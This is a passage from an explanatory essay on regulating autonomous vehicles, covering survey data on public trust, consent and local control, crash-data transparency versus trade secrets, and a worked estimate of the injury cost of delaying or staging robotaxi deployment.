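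Americans have shown little sign so far of trusting autonomous vehicles too much. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict standards. About 79% supported a "vision test" to show that the cars can detect people and objects as well as a human driver can. The survey predates most of Waymo's current evidence, and people may now be too distrustful of a service whose injury record is good.

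Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and agree to its terms, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with it without being asked individually, while the company is still collecting evidence. A faulty update can reach a whole fleet, whereas the mistakes of a new human driver, who also shares the road without asking others, affect one car. Waymo's refusal to pause service during school bus hours in Austin shows how little power a local body may have even when it has video of the problem.

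Elected representatives can give a kind of collective consent. The UK Parliament required ministers to consult businesses, road user groups and road safety groups before putting the safety principles to a vote. In the Consumer Reports survey, 52% of Americans wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles use local roads, and 21% did not. Local control would let residents refuse a risk they dislike, but local bans could also keep a safer service from people who want it.

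Residents can judge the risk only if they can see the data, which they often can't because of documented gaps in American crash reports. Consumer Reports wants reports to include miles driven, any use of remote assistance and whether the car was outside its operating conditions, and it wants state and local officials to have access to them. The Alliance worries that safety cases and incident reports would expose trade secrets and give opponents in lawsuits many internal documents. It proposes confidentiality agreements for reviewers and redacted versions for the public.

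Companies can reasonably cite trade secrets to withhold the design of a neural network or the names of suppliers, but trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold how many miles a fleet has driven in a city, how many people it has injured and how often it has passed a stopped school bus. Fear of lawsuits is harder to dismiss as a reason for secrecy, because a company that expects its safety analysis to appear in court may write less of it down.

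### The cost of waiting

The Alliance argues that lengthy reviews delay "safety-improving technology" and that people get hurt in the meantime. The safety benefit is well documented for injury crashes involving one company, but it has not been established for other companies or for deaths.

Waymo's cars avoided about 1.65 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, according to the company's figures and the more cautious estimate of the human crash rate there. If a review held back 50 million miles of such driving, and each of those miles would have replaced one driven by a human, about 83 more injury crashes would happen.

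A system without a record might be much worse. If it had twice as many injury crashes as human drivers, 50 million miles would add about 116. Let q be the probability that a new system is that bad, and suppose that it otherwise matches Waymo. Waiting for a review that would certainly detect the problem prevents more injury crashes than it causes only if

116 × q > 83 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 42%. For a system with a strong record, a long delay is therefore hard to justify on injuries alone. For a company's first vehicle, an assessor might reasonably put the probability of a serious problem well above or below that figure.

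Regulators can allow the 50 million miles in stages, rather than holding them all back or allowing them all at once. After 5 million miles, a fleet with twice the human injury-crash rate would have had about 23 injury crashes, compared with 12 for human drivers, a gap large enough to justify stopping it. A limited release therefore keeps most of the protection of a long review and loses less of the benefit. It works only if somebody outside the company receives the crash and mileage data promptly and has the power to stop the expansion. Residents of the first city have a particularly strong claim to see those data because they bear the early risk.
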